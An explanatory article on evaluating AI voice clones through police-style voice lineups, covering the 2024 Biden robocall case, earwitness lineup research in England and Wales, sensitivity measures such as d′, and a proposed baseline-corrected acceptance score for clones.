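# Using voice lineups to measure how well AI models impersonate specific people

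## What it means for a model to impersonate a voice

Voice cloning is a form of speech synthesis in which an AI model uses a recording of a particular person to produce new speech that sounds like them. The person is called the target speaker, and the synthetic speech is called the clone. Developers use voice cloning in accessibility tools, voice assistants and film dubbing, and other people have used it for fraud and political deception. Judging how much risk a model poses requires knowing how convincing its clones are. A clone can be convincing in several ways, which need different tests.

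Cloning a voice used to take a large collection of recordings from the speaker, but now takes only seconds of speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual steps. An encoder reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. A speech model trained on many other voices combines the embedding with a text and predicts the acoustic features those words would have in that voice. A vocoder then converts the features into sound. Engineers call this "zero-shot" cloning because the model needs no further training for each new speaker. The model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), for example, trained on more than five million hours of speech and can clone a voice from a three-second recording. A user supplies either the embedding alone or the recording with its transcript.

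In the best-known case of harm, thousands of New Hampshire voters got an automated phone call two days before the state's presidential primary, on 21 January 2024. The call, in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urged them to "save your vote for the November election". According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US telephone regulator, political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script, an acquaintance made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs software, and a calling firm placed 9,581 calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. A jury later acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In November 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters who had sued; according to Insurance Journal (2025), he refuses to pay either sum.

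As evidence of the resemblance, the FCC's order cites news reports that describe the voice as an imitation of Biden's. So people could tell whom the voice was supposed to be, but we don't know how many of them would have believed it was him, or whether they would have accepted the voice of some other elderly American man just as readily.

### Identity, realness and machine acceptance

An experimenter can ask someone who has just heard a voice clone for two kinds of judgement. An identity judgement is about who is speaking, or whether the clip and another come from the same person. A realness judgement is about whether the clip is human or AI-generated. Clones can also be tested without a listener, using automatic speaker verification (ASV), software that banks use to check callers. ASV scores how likely two recordings are to come from the same speaker, and either accepts the clone as the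 target speaker or rejects it.

These come apart in practice. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, cloned voices from recordings of real meetings with several systems. One of them, F5-TTS, got the highest score of any system on the automatic speaker measures, which combine the similarity of speaker embeddings with the rate of breaths and other non-verbal sounds. Listeners then heard each clone next to the real recording of the same words and picked the one they thought was real. They picked the F5-TTS clone in 1% of rounds. (An undetectable clone would get 50% on this test, since listeners would be guessing.)

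The listeners' explanations make the result less strange. They said that the real recordings had background conversation, breathing and microphone noise, and that the clones mostly kept a steady pace, while real speakers speed up and slow down. These cues have little to do with whose voice it is, so a clone can have the right voice and still be recognizable as a clone because it lacks background sound. With only three listeners, the exact percentage deserves little weight, but the gap between first place and 1% is hard to explain by their individual quirks.

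A model can also produce a voice that sounds human but not like the person it is meant to copy. Suppose it clones a woman from Glasgow and gets her pitch and timbre about right, but makes her accent more standard. A stranger who hears the clip may be sure that a human is speaking, while her daughter may be equally sure that it isn't her mother. According to Sun and colleagues, models that learn by minimising their average error tend to drift towards the average voice, so the speech sounds human but loses what was particular to the speaker.

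*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) draws the same distinction and reports a large body of listener judgements. Listeners answered "different people" 41% of the time when they compared a clone with a real recording of its target speaker. The same listeners gave that answer 31% of the time when they compared two real recordings of one speaker made on different occasions. Tang and Groh also say that a bank's ASV system would probably accept some clones that a person would hear as someone else.

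It matters which measure a developer reports, because one is often used in place of another. Sun and colleagues list ASV similarity scores among the common measures of whether a clone has captured its target's identity, so a claim about how a voice sounds may rest on a score that involved no listeners. Deepfake detectors add to the confusion because they are also software, but they check whether speech is synthetic, not who is talking. Baroudi and colleagues ran one on the meeting recordings, and it caught only 36% of the F5-TTS clones, although those clones almost never fooled human listeners.

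### Ways of asking a listener

The most common test in papers on speech synthesis is a similarity rating. *VoiceDesigner* (2026), which describes a system that generates and edits voices, had 110 trained listeners compare clones with reference recordings and score them on separate five-point scales for timbre and speaking style. Ratings are easy to collect and good for ranking systems, but much less useful for judging whether a clone would pass for its target. An average of 4.1 out of 5 doesn't show whether a listener would take the clone for the person, because no point on the scale marks where "very similar" becomes "the same person". Two listeners can also hear the same thing and score it differently.

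A same-or-different test requires listeners to decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. In Tang and Groh's version, listeners hear a reference recording, a short beep with a second of silence on either side, and then a comparison recording. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners two clips back to back, with different words in each, and did not tell them that some of the voices were synthetic. Listeners who know this may start listening for glitches and judge whether the voices are real instead of whether they belong to the same person.

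For a real-or-fake judgement, the experimenter tells listeners that some clips are AI-generated. Barrington and colleagues gave this task to a separate group, who heard one clip at a time. Baroudi and colleagues' paired version is easier because listeners can compare the clone directly with a real recording and only have to decide which is worse.

The remaining method is the voice lineup, which police use with witnesses who heard an offender but did not see them. The listener hears a voice, then later hears a set of recorded voices and either picks out the original voice or says that it is absent. The voices in the set that belong to other people are called foils. Unlike in the two-clip task, the listener has to remember the voice and has several plausible candidates to choose from. A clone that resembles its target only in sounding like, say, a middle-aged Texan man has no advantage over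 foils that also sound like middle-aged Texan men.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Scoring for any task has to account for listeners who lean towards one answer. In same-or-different trials that use only real recordings, a "same" answer is a hit if both clips come from one speaker and a false alarm if they come from two. The hit rate is the share of same-speaker trials that are hits, and the false-alarm rate is the share of different-speaker trials that are false alarms.

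Response bias is a listener's tendency to favor one answer regardless of what they hear. Someone who answers "same" on every trial has a hit rate of 100%, but would also accept every clone, however bad. The bias can also go the other way. Tang and Groh cite earlier experiments in which listeners tended to hear two recordings of one speaker as two people, though less so when they knew the speaker.

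To separate bias from ability, psychologists use a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The idea behind the formula is that each pair of clips gives the listener a stronger or weaker impression that the speaker is the same. Same-speaker pairs give stronger impressions on average, but their distribution overlaps with that of different-speaker pairs. The listener answers "same" when the impression is above some cutoff. A more lenient cutoff raises both hits and false alarms, but it doesn't change the distance between the centres of the two distributions. If both distributions are roughly normal and equally wide, d′ is that distance. A d′ of 0 means that the listener cannot tell the two kinds of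 pair apart.

Percent correct mixes the two things up. Suppose two listeners each judge 50 same-speaker pairs and 50 different-speaker pairs:

| | "Same" on same-speaker pairs | "Same" on different-speaker pairs | Percent correct | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listener A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% | 1.68 |
| Listener B | 49 of 50 (98%) | 19 of 50 (38%) | 80% | 2.36 |

Two listeners, A and B, each get 80 out of 100 answers right. B is better at telling voices apart but loses that advantage by answering "same" too readily. If an experimenter then plays them both clones and counts only how often each answers "same", B's leniency will inflate B's count, and the experimenter could not detect this from the clone trials alone.

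In Barrington and colleagues' identity task, the median listener answered "same" on 100% of pairs with two real clips of one speaker, 83% of pairs with a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of pairs with two different, similar-sounding people. Without the pairs of different people, the 83% could have come from listeners saying "same" to nearly everything.

The published results of their realness task are enough to estimate d′. Listeners were right about 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. If "AI-generated" is the answer to be detected, the hit rate is 60.8% and the false-alarm rate, the share of real clips that listeners wrongly called AI, is 32.6%. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, which is well above guessing and well below either listener in the table. This estimate is rough because it comes from group averages, not from each listener's own d′.

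More than half of the listeners in the identity task answered "same" on every pair of real clips from the same speaker. Their individual scores can't be calculated directly because z(100%) is infinite. Analysts usually solve this by counting half an error for the listener, which is harmless with many trials but badly distorts the score with five or six.

### The voice and the rest of the call

All of these tests measure the voice, but a deception has other parts, and Kramer chose his with some care. According to the FCC, the caller ID on his robocalls displayed a number from the household of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was working on the campaign to write in Biden's name. He told investigators he wanted a New Hampshire number because people there are more likely to answer a local call. He put "malarkey" in the script because he considered it Biden's signature catchphrase.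 A voter who believed the call may have been persuaded by the number or the word as much as by the voice.

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) records that the three voters who sued over the cloned Biden call each realised it was not from him, and that each of them voted. The reaction of three people who went to court does not show what the other recipients thought. Nor does it show that the clone was poor, because they may have found the voice perfect but the request not to vote absurd, coming from a president whose supporters were trying to get out the vote. Conversely, a mediocre clone may be enough to fool a frightened parent on a bad line.

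Impersonating someone in a robocall is simpler than in a live call, because the recording never has to answer anyone. In a live call, the impersonator has to reply in time, know what the real person would know, and handle unexpected questions. A voice clone could fool every listener in a lineup and still fail in a live call, so its lineup score doesn't measure how often a scam would succeed.

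## How a police voice lineup works and how often listeners get it right

Police in England and Wales have had official advice on voice lineups since 2003, when the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, issued a circular. Psychologists and phoneticians have since tested parts of the procedure on more than 1,300 listeners. Anyone putting an AI voice clone in a lineup needs these results, because they show how often listeners pick out the real person.

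### The procedure in England and Wales

Before 2003, police forces improvised their voice lineups. Witnesses at an ordinary identity parade could ask the people in it to speak, although the police had chosen those people for their looks. Some forces made recordings instead. *The 'IVIP' Project* (McDougall, Saunders and Smith, 2025) describes the case of a shopkeeper who was the victim of a masked robbery. The police played him recordings of eleven foils reading aloud from the defendant's interview, mixed with the defendant speaking the same words naturally. People can tell reading from ordinary speech fairly easily, so the defendant stood out whatever his voice was like, but the Court of Appeal still accepted the evidence.

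The 2003 advice grew out of a trial, *R v Khan and Bains*. John McFarlane, a detective sergeant in London, worked on the case with Francis Nolan, a Cambridge phonetician. As Smith, Bird and colleagues (2020) recount in *Voice parade procedures*, the two defendants were accused of murder by arson, and a witness picked the younger one's voice from a lineup. The defence argued that there was too little evidence to continue, but the judge considered the lineup a sufficient safeguard, and the trial ended in convictions. McFarlane then wrote up the method, borrowing much of it from the existing rules for face lineups.

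*Ear-catching versus eye-catching* (McDougall, 2021) describes how a voice lineup is prepared. The police send a recording of the suspect's interview to a forensic phonetician, an expert in speech sounds. If the suspect has a very unusual accent or some other striking peculiarity, the phonetician advises against a lineup. Otherwise the phonetician cuts short phrases out of the interview, such as "about half past three" or "round the corner", and splices them into a 60-second collage. The phrases are jumbled so that no story develops, and none relates to the crime.

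The phonetician also picks eight foils with similar voices and backgrounds from at least 20 interviews in unrelated cases, and makes a collage for each. Before the witness hears anything, other people listen to the lineup to check that the suspect doesn't stand out.

An officer then plays the witness all nine voices in one of three random orders, while a slide shows a letter for each voice. The witness learns beforehand that the offender may or may not be among them, and must hear every voice at least once before choosing. The witness can also ask to hear any voice again. Researchers call this a serial lineup, as opposed to a sequential lineup, in which the witness answers yes or no after each voice.

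Most of this work is meant to stop the witness from picking the suspect for reasons other than his voice. A witness to an arson, for example, might pick him because he was the only one of nine men to mention petrol, or the only one not reading from a script.

It also makes the procedure expensive, and police seldom use it. Preparing a voice lineup costs several thousand pounds, compared with a few hundred for a video lineup of faces. Four of the 41 forces that answered a freedom-of-information request had used the Home Office procedure between 2005 and 2015. When McDougall and colleagues surveyed 58 police officers in 2023, only 5% knew the advice existed.

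Dutch guidelines recommend only six voices, with samples of no more than 20 seconds, according to *Identifying unfamiliar voices* (Pautz, McDougall and colleagues, 2023). Both countries based their numbers largely on practice with face lineups, so it was unclear whether either country's numbers suited voices.

### How often listeners pick the right voice

Pautz and colleagues ran an online experiment with 271 people aged 18 to 40 who had grown up in England. The listeners thought they had signed up for a study of voice perception. Each heard a man talking for 60 seconds in a staged phone call to an accomplice, with the accomplice's side cut out. They then spent five minutes searching a grid of letters for the names of fruits while a recording of background chatter played. The experimenters waited until after this task to tell them they would have to pick out the man's voice, because witnesses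 to a crime usually pay attention to what is happening and don't try to memorize a voice.

Listeners then heard nine voices, once each, in samples of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Sample length made no reliable difference to accuracy. The samples came from simulated police interviews, so the target speaker never repeated what he had said on the phone. Listeners had read that the target might not be in the lineup, and after hearing all nine voices they chose one or answered "none". About half of the listeners got target-absent lineups, in which another foil replaced the target.

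Each listener did only one lineup, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. Many earwitness experiments have used only one or two target speakers, which makes it hard to know whether the results depend on one distinctive voice. Pautz and colleagues used six target speakers, who had four English accents between them. They then repeated the experiment with six-voice lineups and 270 new listeners.

| | Nine voices | Six voices |
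| --- | --- | --- |
| Target present: picked the target speaker | 51 of 134 (38%) | 51 of 134 (38%) |
| Target present: picked a foil | 74 (55%) | 69 (51%) |
| Target present: answered "none" | 9 (7%) | 14 (10%) |
| Target absent: picked a foil | 117 of 137 (85%) | 110 of 136 (81%) |
| Target absent: answered "none" | 20 (15%) | 26 (19%) |

A hit rate of 38% is low, but these listeners did better than guessing. In the nine-voice lineups, they picked the target speaker 51 times and the eight foils a total of 74 times, or about nine times each. A clone that nobody could tell from the target speaker's real voice would also score about 38% in these lineups, so a clone that scored 35% would be almost as convincing as the real voice.

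Listeners did much worse when the target speaker was missing. In the nine-voice experiment 85% of them picked someone anyway. Only 15% correctly answered "none", which is not reliably better than the 10% to expect from people choosing among ten answers at random. (That benchmark is a bit arbitrary, since someone who is guessing may be less inclined to answer "none" than to name a voice.)

Listeners showed little sign of noticing when the target was absent. They picked a voice in 93% of target-present lineups and 85% of target-absent ones. If any pick counts as the answer "he is here", d′ is only about 0.4.

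Other experiments have found the same problem. Smith and colleagues (2020) cite one from 1994 in which only one of 76 listeners correctly answered that the target speaker was absent. One explanation they discuss is that listeners may compare the voices with one another and pick the closest match, even if it isn't very close. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because listeners in Smith and colleagues' own experiments also picked many foils when they had to judge each voice as they heard it. The paper gives more weight to a second explanation, that a person's voice changes from one occasion to the next. A listener who notices that a foil sounds a little off can attribute the difference to the man being calmer than he was on the phone.

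In Tang and Groh's same-or-different task, listeners fairly often mistook one speaker for two. A lineup may instead make listeners more likely to mistake two speakers for one, because being given several candidates encourages them to pick someone.

It is hard to know how real witnesses would compare with these listeners. Pautz and colleagues think they might do better, since many hear the offender for longer than a minute and some will have gone over the voice in their minds. The foils in the experiment were also unusually alike, because they came from databases of young men with the same accent. But voice memory gets worse with time, and real lineups usually take place around three weeks after the crime, while these listeners waited only five minutes.

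### The number of voices and their order

The hit rate stayed at 38% when the lineup was cut from nine voices to six. Pautz and colleagues estimated a d′ of 1.03 for nine voices and 0.85 for six, with no reliable difference between them. These estimates exclude listeners who picked a foil when the target speaker was in the lineup, so they aren't comparable with the 0.4 above, which includes those listeners.

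The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of lineup size, because the researchers made the smaller lineups by dropping the three voices that sounded least like the target speaker's. Listeners had fewer foils to choose from, but the remaining foils were closer matches, and the two changes may have offset each other.

Pautz and colleagues still recommend nine voices, to protect innocent suspects. When the police have the wrong man, the witness faces a target-absent lineup. If witnesses then answer at random, they have a 10% chance of picking the innocent suspect from nine voices and a 14% chance from six. Earlier researchers had disagreed widely about the right number, which was six in one study and 20 in another. A lineup of 20 would protect suspects well but take a great deal of work to build. Larger lineups also help when testing clones, because listeners are less likely to pick a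 clone by luck.

The order of the voices affected accuracy more than their number did. Pautz and colleagues put the target speaker third or seventh in the nine-voice lineups and second or fifth in the six-voice lineups. Listeners who heard him in the earlier position were almost twice as likely to identify him, and the pattern was similar for both lineup sizes.

The researchers suspect that listeners' attention fades as the lineup goes on, or that each new voice interferes with the memory of the first. Listeners may also simply favor early voices, whoever is speaking. The analysis covered only correct picks of the target speaker, so it can't separate these possibilities. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who always played the clone third and the real recording seventh could make a mediocre clone look better than the person it copies. Rotating every voice through every position prevents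 this.

### Deciding after each voice

In a serial lineup, the listener has to remember the original voice along with all the others. A sequential lineup should be easier on memory. Smith and colleagues (2020) were the first to compare the two directly.

The first experiment used only serial lineups. After hearing the target speaker for 30 seconds, 92 listeners heard nine voices twice before making a decision. They picked the target speaker in 39% of target-present lineups and correctly said the speaker was absent in 6% of target-absent ones. In a second experiment, with 91 new listeners, some did the serial lineup and others did a sequential lineup, answering yes or no after each voice, with only the first "yes" counting. The sequential group was more accurate by about 16 percentage points.

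However, the sequential lineup may have looked good in these results because the serial group did unusually badly. Listeners in the second experiment picked the target speaker from serial lineups only 17% of the time, down from 39% in the first, with the same speakers and nearly the same procedure. Smith and colleagues suggest that the second group, mostly undergraduates, may have been less motivated. The drop could also be due to chance, because the 91 participants were split across four conditions, with only about 23 in each.

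A larger experiment supports that reading. *Evaluating Earwitness Identification Procedures* (Smith, Roeser and colleagues, 2023) used the same lineup recordings with 533 listeners, who this time heard the target speaker for 60 seconds. All the listeners learned that the offender might be absent from the lineup, but half also read that picking someone in that case "could lead to a wrongful conviction".

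| Lineup | Warning | Picked the target speaker when present | Answered "not present" when absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serial | Standard | 47% | 14% |
| Serial | Strong | 45% | 27% |
| Sequential | Standard | 38% | 15% |
| Sequential | Strong | 47% | 26% |

The sequential lineup had no advantage when listeners got the standard warning, which the 2020 experiments used. Smith and colleagues (2023) found a somewhat higher d′ for sequential lineups, but the difference probably came from the listeners who got the strong warning.

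The researchers also checked whether the number of hearings explained the conflict. Listeners in the 2020 serial lineups had heard the voices twice, and those in the new experiment only once, so the second hearing might have made listeners less accurate. The researchers found no sign of this when another 108 people heard the serial lineup twice. These listeners picked the target speaker 45% of the time, about as often as people who heard it once.

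McDougall and colleagues mention another comparison, in which listeners could answer "yes" to several voices and choose one afterwards. There was no difference in accuracy there either. The original advantage was probably a fluke, or at least much smaller than it first appeared.

### Stronger warnings

The strong warning nearly doubled the share of listeners who correctly rejected a target-absent lineup. In serial lineups, it also raised the share who wrongly answered "not present" from 9% to 21%. Smith and colleagues (2023) conclude that the warning made listeners more reluctant to pick anyone, without making them better at telling voices apart. This is a change in response bias, as described in the previous section. The researchers still saw some merit in the warning as a protection for innocent suspects.

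McDougall and colleagues describe a later experiment that compared three warnings: the standard one, the one about wrongful convictions, and an even stronger one, which added that recognizing voices can be very difficult and that witnesses should choose only if very sure. Stronger warnings again produced more correct rejections, but this time they also produced fewer hits. After either of the stronger warnings, listeners no longer did better than chance at telling the target speaker from the foils. McDougall and colleagues therefore recommend the standard warning alone.

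This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where about as many listeners picked the target speaker with the strong warning as without it. McDougall and colleagues give no counts for the later experiment, whose full report was still in preparation, so the size of the drop is unclear. But both experiments show that one extra sentence can change how readily people pick a voice. Two laboratories testing the same clone could therefore get different pick rates just because their instructions differed.

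### Why confidence is a weak guide

Listeners mostly don't know when they are right, so an experimenter can't rely on their confidence to set aside guesses. In the experiments by Smith and colleagues (2020), listeners rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the ratings were about 5.5 whether or not the answer was correct. In the 2023 experiments, confidence was above 8 in serial lineups with the standard warning, although fewer than half of the listeners answered correctly.

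Pautz and colleagues found that accurate listeners were more confident than inaccurate ones with 60-second samples in nine-voice lineups and with 15-second samples in six-voice lineups, but not in the other four combinations of sample length and lineup size. They suggest that this has to do with how difficult each lineup felt, but such an inconsistent link could also be noise.

The link between confidence and accuracy is weak probably because confidence reflects how well a voice matches the listener's memory. A foil can also match that memory well, since the phonetician chose the foils for sounding like the suspect. The memory is rough after a minute of speech, and the listener cannot check it. Someone who remembers the voice as slightly deeper than it was may feel sure about a foil with a slightly deeper voice.

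Some of the weakness may also come from how researchers measure confidence. When most people choose ratings near the middle of the scale, as they did in 2020, the ratings vary too little to track anything. Because each person does only one lineup, a cautious listener's 5 and a bold listener's 8 may also reflect the same certainty.

Jurors tend to believe a confident witness, so Smith and colleagues (2020) want judges to warn them that such confidence can mislead. An experimenter who kept only the confident answers about a voice clone would discard data with little reason to think the remaining answers were more accurate.

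### Official guidance since 2023

The official procedure in England and Wales has not changed in response to these experiments. The Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code D* (2023), the revised code of practice on identifying suspects, took effect on 20 December 2023. It has detailed rules for face lineups, but for voices it only lets police hold a lineup where they think it appropriate, and a note refers them to the 2003 circular. Scotland has firmer guidance. Under the Crown Office and Procurator Fiscal Service's *Lord Advocate's guidelines on the conduct of visual identification procedures* (2007), police should hold a separate voice lineup when the purpose is mainly to identify someone by voice.

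McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their team was working with the police on revised guidelines for England and Wales. They recommend cutting the samples from 60 seconds to 15, which would make lineups quicker and cheaper to prepare, while keeping the nine voices, the standard warning and the decision at the end. They also want Code D to cover voice lineups explicitly, so that police know what to do and defendants have clear rules to cite when a lineup goes wrong.

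## Putting a cloned voice in the lineup and scoring the result

In a test of voice cloning, the clone takes the place of an innocent suspect who happens to sound like the offender. The real speaker is absent, so the correct answer is "none". Police design lineups to prevent witnesses from picking the wrong voice, but in this test a listener who picks the clone has shown that the model works.

Police want as few wrong picks as possible, so researchers look for instructions that reduce them. An experimenter testing a clone instead needs to know what the number of picks means, whether it is high or low. A developer could make any model look safer by using the strong warning that Smith and colleagues tested, so a clone's pick rate means little until the experimenter has run other lineups under the same conditions.

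### Three lineups that differ in one voice

Every listener first hears the real target speaker, for a minute or so. After a delay, the experimenter randomly assigns each listener to one of three lineups:

| Lineup | Voice being tested | Other voices | What the pick rate shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-voice | A new recording of the target speaker | Eight foils | How often listeners recognize the real person |
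| Clone | The clone | The same eight foils | How often listeners take the clone for that person |
| Foil-only | A ninth foil | The same eight foils | How often listeners pick a voice of the same general type |

Pautz and colleagues already used the real-voice and foil-only lineups. To test a model, an experimenter would only have to add a third group of listeners, who hear a lineup with the clone in place of the target speaker.

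The real-voice lineup needs a new recording because listeners might otherwise recognize the clip instead of the speaker. *The Individual Lay Listener as a Variable in Speaker Individualisation Tasks* (Schäfer, 2023) criticizes the Glasgow Voice Memory Test for allowing this. Listeners in that test learn eight voices from half-second vowels and later hear exactly the same vowels mixed with new ones. In a lineup, a repeated clip would raise the pick rate for the real voice and make the clone look worse by comparison.

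The clone shouldn't come from the recording that listeners heard first, either. A clone made from that recording could pick up the speaker's mood that day or the sound of the room, which the new real recording would lack. Tang and Groh avoided this in their same-or-different test by making each clone from the real comparison recording and playing both against a separate reference. A lineup can do the same with two recordings of the target speaker. Listeners hear the first at the start, and the second is both the real voice in the lineup and the source of the clone.

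### Adding the real voice and the clone together

A fourth lineup could contain both the real voice and the clone, to show how listeners who pick the clone would have answered without it. Suppose 38% of listeners pick the real voice when the clone is absent. If only 25% pick it when the clone is present, some listeners who would have picked the real voice chose the clone instead. If the figure stays at 38%, the listeners who picked the clone would otherwise have chosen a foil or answered "none".

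This lineup can't replace the other three, because the clone and the real voice take picks from each other. If the clone were perfect, listeners would have no basis for choosing between them, and each might get around 20% of the picks. A mediocre clone that got 30% in a lineup without the real voice would then seem better than the perfect one.

Comparing a clone directly with the real voice is also a harder test than most real impersonations, because listeners may simply choose the closest match. *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, a paper on AI-generated faces for police lineups, describes the same risk with eyewitnesses who see all the faces at once. A clone could lose to the real voice every time and still fool the same listeners when they hear it without the real voice, as they usually would on a scam call.

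If two of the nine voices are almost identical, listeners may also suspect that one is a copy, and some will then choose whichever of the two sounds more real.

### The nearest existing experiments

No published study appears to have put a clone in a full voice lineup with foils, a real-voice condition and a foil-only condition. The July 2026 conference programme of the forensic phoneticians' international association, IAFPA (2026), lists related talks by Justin Lo and Hope McVean on how listeners perceive speaker identity in AI-converted speech, but none of its titles mentions a clone in a lineup.

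The closest experiment, *Your robot, my voice* (Kuch, Heisler and colleagues, 2025), was about making robots likable. Fifty people talked to a robot head that used three voices. One was a clone of the participant's own voice, made from five sentences they had read aloud without knowing why. When the researchers asked whether any voice was a clone of theirs, eight people said they had recognized one, and seven identified the right voice. After the researchers told everyone there was a clone, 38 of the 50 picked it out.

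That 76% is hard to interpret. One of the other two voices was deliberately of the opposite gender, so most participants had only two plausible candidates and would be right half the time by guessing. The voices also included no real recording of the participant, so we don't know how many people would have recognized themselves. Still, the jump from seven to 38 shows that the result depends heavily on whether listeners know that a clone is present.

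*Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* (Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing memory for a speaker. Its 25 listeners learned the voices, faces and names of four men. In a brain scanner, they then heard a real recording of one of the men followed by 12 test clips, and judged whether each clip was the same man. They were right 87% of the time for real clips and 69% for clones.

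With the clones, listeners missed 29% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 30% of the clips that imitated one of the other men, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The same listeners also judged whether clips contained the same words, and did about equally well with real voices (90%) and clones (89%). So the clones were about as intelligible as the real voices, but had lost some of the information that identifies the speaker. The researchers made the clones with an older statistical method, and current models may do much better.

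### Lineups compared with same-or-different pairs

Same-or-different pairs are the obvious alternative to a lineup, and far more common in research on clones, but they hardly test memory.

Schäfer's experiments show how much harder it is to remember a voice than to compare two clips. In the first, 100 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. In the second, another 100 listeners heard eight voices three times each, then judged whether the voices in 16 new clips, half of them from those eight speakers, were "old" or "new".

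| | Average correct | Average d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two clips | 75% | 1.38 |
| Remembering eight voices | 55.5% | 0.26 |

Guessing would give 50% in both. Listeners in the memory test had to remember eight voices instead of one, so the drop would probably be smaller for a lineup.

The two tasks may also draw on different abilities. Schäfer invited 30 people from the first experiment back for the second about three months later, and their scores on the two were barely correlated (r = 0.14). One woman got 94% of the pairs right but only 50% on the memory test. Thirty people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and a 16-question test is a noisy measure of ability. But Schäfer cites two larger comparisons of other voice tests, which found correlations of only 0.24 and 0.30.

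We can't use a clone's result in paired comparisons to infer how it would do in a lineup. Listeners might notice a slightly wrong accent when they hear it next to the real voice, but miss it five minutes later. Such flaws are harder to catch in a lineup, which is closer to the situation of someone who answers the phone and has no recording to compare the caller with.

Pairs have a large practical advantage because each listener can judge many of them. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 people, who would have given only 1,290 answers if each had done one lineup. Having so many trials also makes it easy to add controls. For example, Tang and Groh paired real recordings with clones of a different speaker. Listeners answered "same" for 27% of these pairs, against 26% when the different speaker's recording was real, so they weren't more inclined to say "same" or "different"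 just because a voice was synthetic.

Repeated trials can affect how a listener judges later lineups, though. A listener who hears one odd-sounding clone may be on guard for the next, and someone who hears the same speaker repeatedly starts to learn the voice. Giving each listener a single lineup avoids both problems.

A lineup also makes it harder for a vague resemblance to pass. In an experiment by the psychologist A. Daniel Yarmey, people who had met a target speaker were less likely to mistake a very similar foil for the target in a six-voice lineup than when they heard the foil alone. The other voices in a lineup draw some of the picks that a merely similar voice would get, which psychologists call filler siphoning. An experimenter who uses pairs of voices has to include pairs of different speakers who sound alike to account for vague resemblance.

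Paver and McDougall (2026) are planning an experiment on voice memory that combines features of both methods. Listeners will hear a speaker for about 20 seconds, do a distracting task, and then answer yes or no to each of eight three-second clips, two from each of four speakers. With a clone among the clips, this design would test memory and still give eight answers per listener. Those answers wouldn't be independent, because a listener who has just said yes to one voice may be reluctant to say yes to another.

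Pairs are better than lineups for ranking models or finding small differences between them, because a lineup needs too many people. But showing that a clone would pass for someone the listener remembers requires a lineup.

### Baseline-corrected acceptance

The three lineups give three pick rates, which the experimenter can combine into one score:

baseline-corrected acceptance = (clone − foil) / (real − foil)

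Here "clone" and "real" are the shares of listeners who picked the clone and the real voice in their respective lineups, and "foil" is the average share who picked each voice in the foil-only lineup. A clone picked as often as a foil scores 0, and one picked as often as the real voice scores 1. This is a new measure, not an established one in voice research, though it closely resembles the correction for guessing in multiple-choice exams. It also works for same-or-different pairs, with the share of "same" answers in place of the pick rates.

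Scores can fall below 0 or above 1. A clone with an obvious robotic buzz may get fewer picks than a foil, which makes its score negative. A score above 1 may be due to chance. It may also mean that the clone resembles the first recording in ways that the new real recording does not, for instance because the experimenter made the clone from the first recording.

The score's main attraction is that careless listeners don't bias it. If half of the listeners choose at random, all three pick rates move towards 10% (with nine voices and "none" to choose from), and the differences between them shrink by half. This halves both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the score stays the same on average but becomes less precise.

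Sensitivity (d′) is the standard alternative to baseline-corrected acceptance. For a lineup, the clone's d′ is z(clone) − z(foil), and the real voice's d′ is z(real) − z(foil). Random answers lower both d′ and baseline-corrected acceptance. A change in response bias shouldn't affect d′, but it can slightly shift baseline-corrected acceptance. It makes sense to report both measures, along with the raw counts so that others can recalculate them.

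Baseline-corrected acceptance becomes unreliable when listeners can barely recognize the real voice. In one of the small serial-lineup experiments that Smith, Bird and colleagues ran in 2020, only 17% of listeners picked the target speaker. If about 10% pick an average foil, the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers seven percentage points. In a group of 23 people, one listener switching to or from the clone would then move its score by about 0.6. The remedy is to make the task easier, for example by letting listeners hear the target speaker for longer at the start, because no scoring formula can correct this problem.

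### A worked example

The nine-voice experiment by Pautz and colleagues supplies real numbers for two of the three lineups. Listeners picked the target speaker in 51 of 134 target-present lineups. In the 137 target-absent lineups they picked a foil 117 times, which is 13 picks for each of the nine voices, or 9.5%. Now suppose that another 134 listeners had heard a clone in the target speaker's place and 40 of them had picked it. (The clone and its 40 picks are invented.)

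| Voice | Pick rate | Baseline-corrected acceptance | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average foil | 9.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Clone (invented) | 29.9% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Target speaker | 38.1% | 1 | 1.01 |

The clone's score is (29.9 − 9.5) / (38.1 − 9.5) = 0.71, which means its pick rate is 71% of the way from an average foil's to the real person's. This doesn't mean it fooled 71% of listeners, since only 30% picked it.

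The foil rate has to come from lineups without the target speaker. Foils that appeared alongside him got only 6.9% of the picks each, because many listeners chose him instead. Using 6.9% as the baseline would give the clone a score of 0.74.

The real voice's d′ of 1.01 is close to the 1.03 that Pautz and colleagues report, but the match is a coincidence. Their figure leaves out the listeners who picked a foil when the target speaker was present. The calculation here includes all 134 listeners, because someone who picks a foil over the clone has not accepted the clone.

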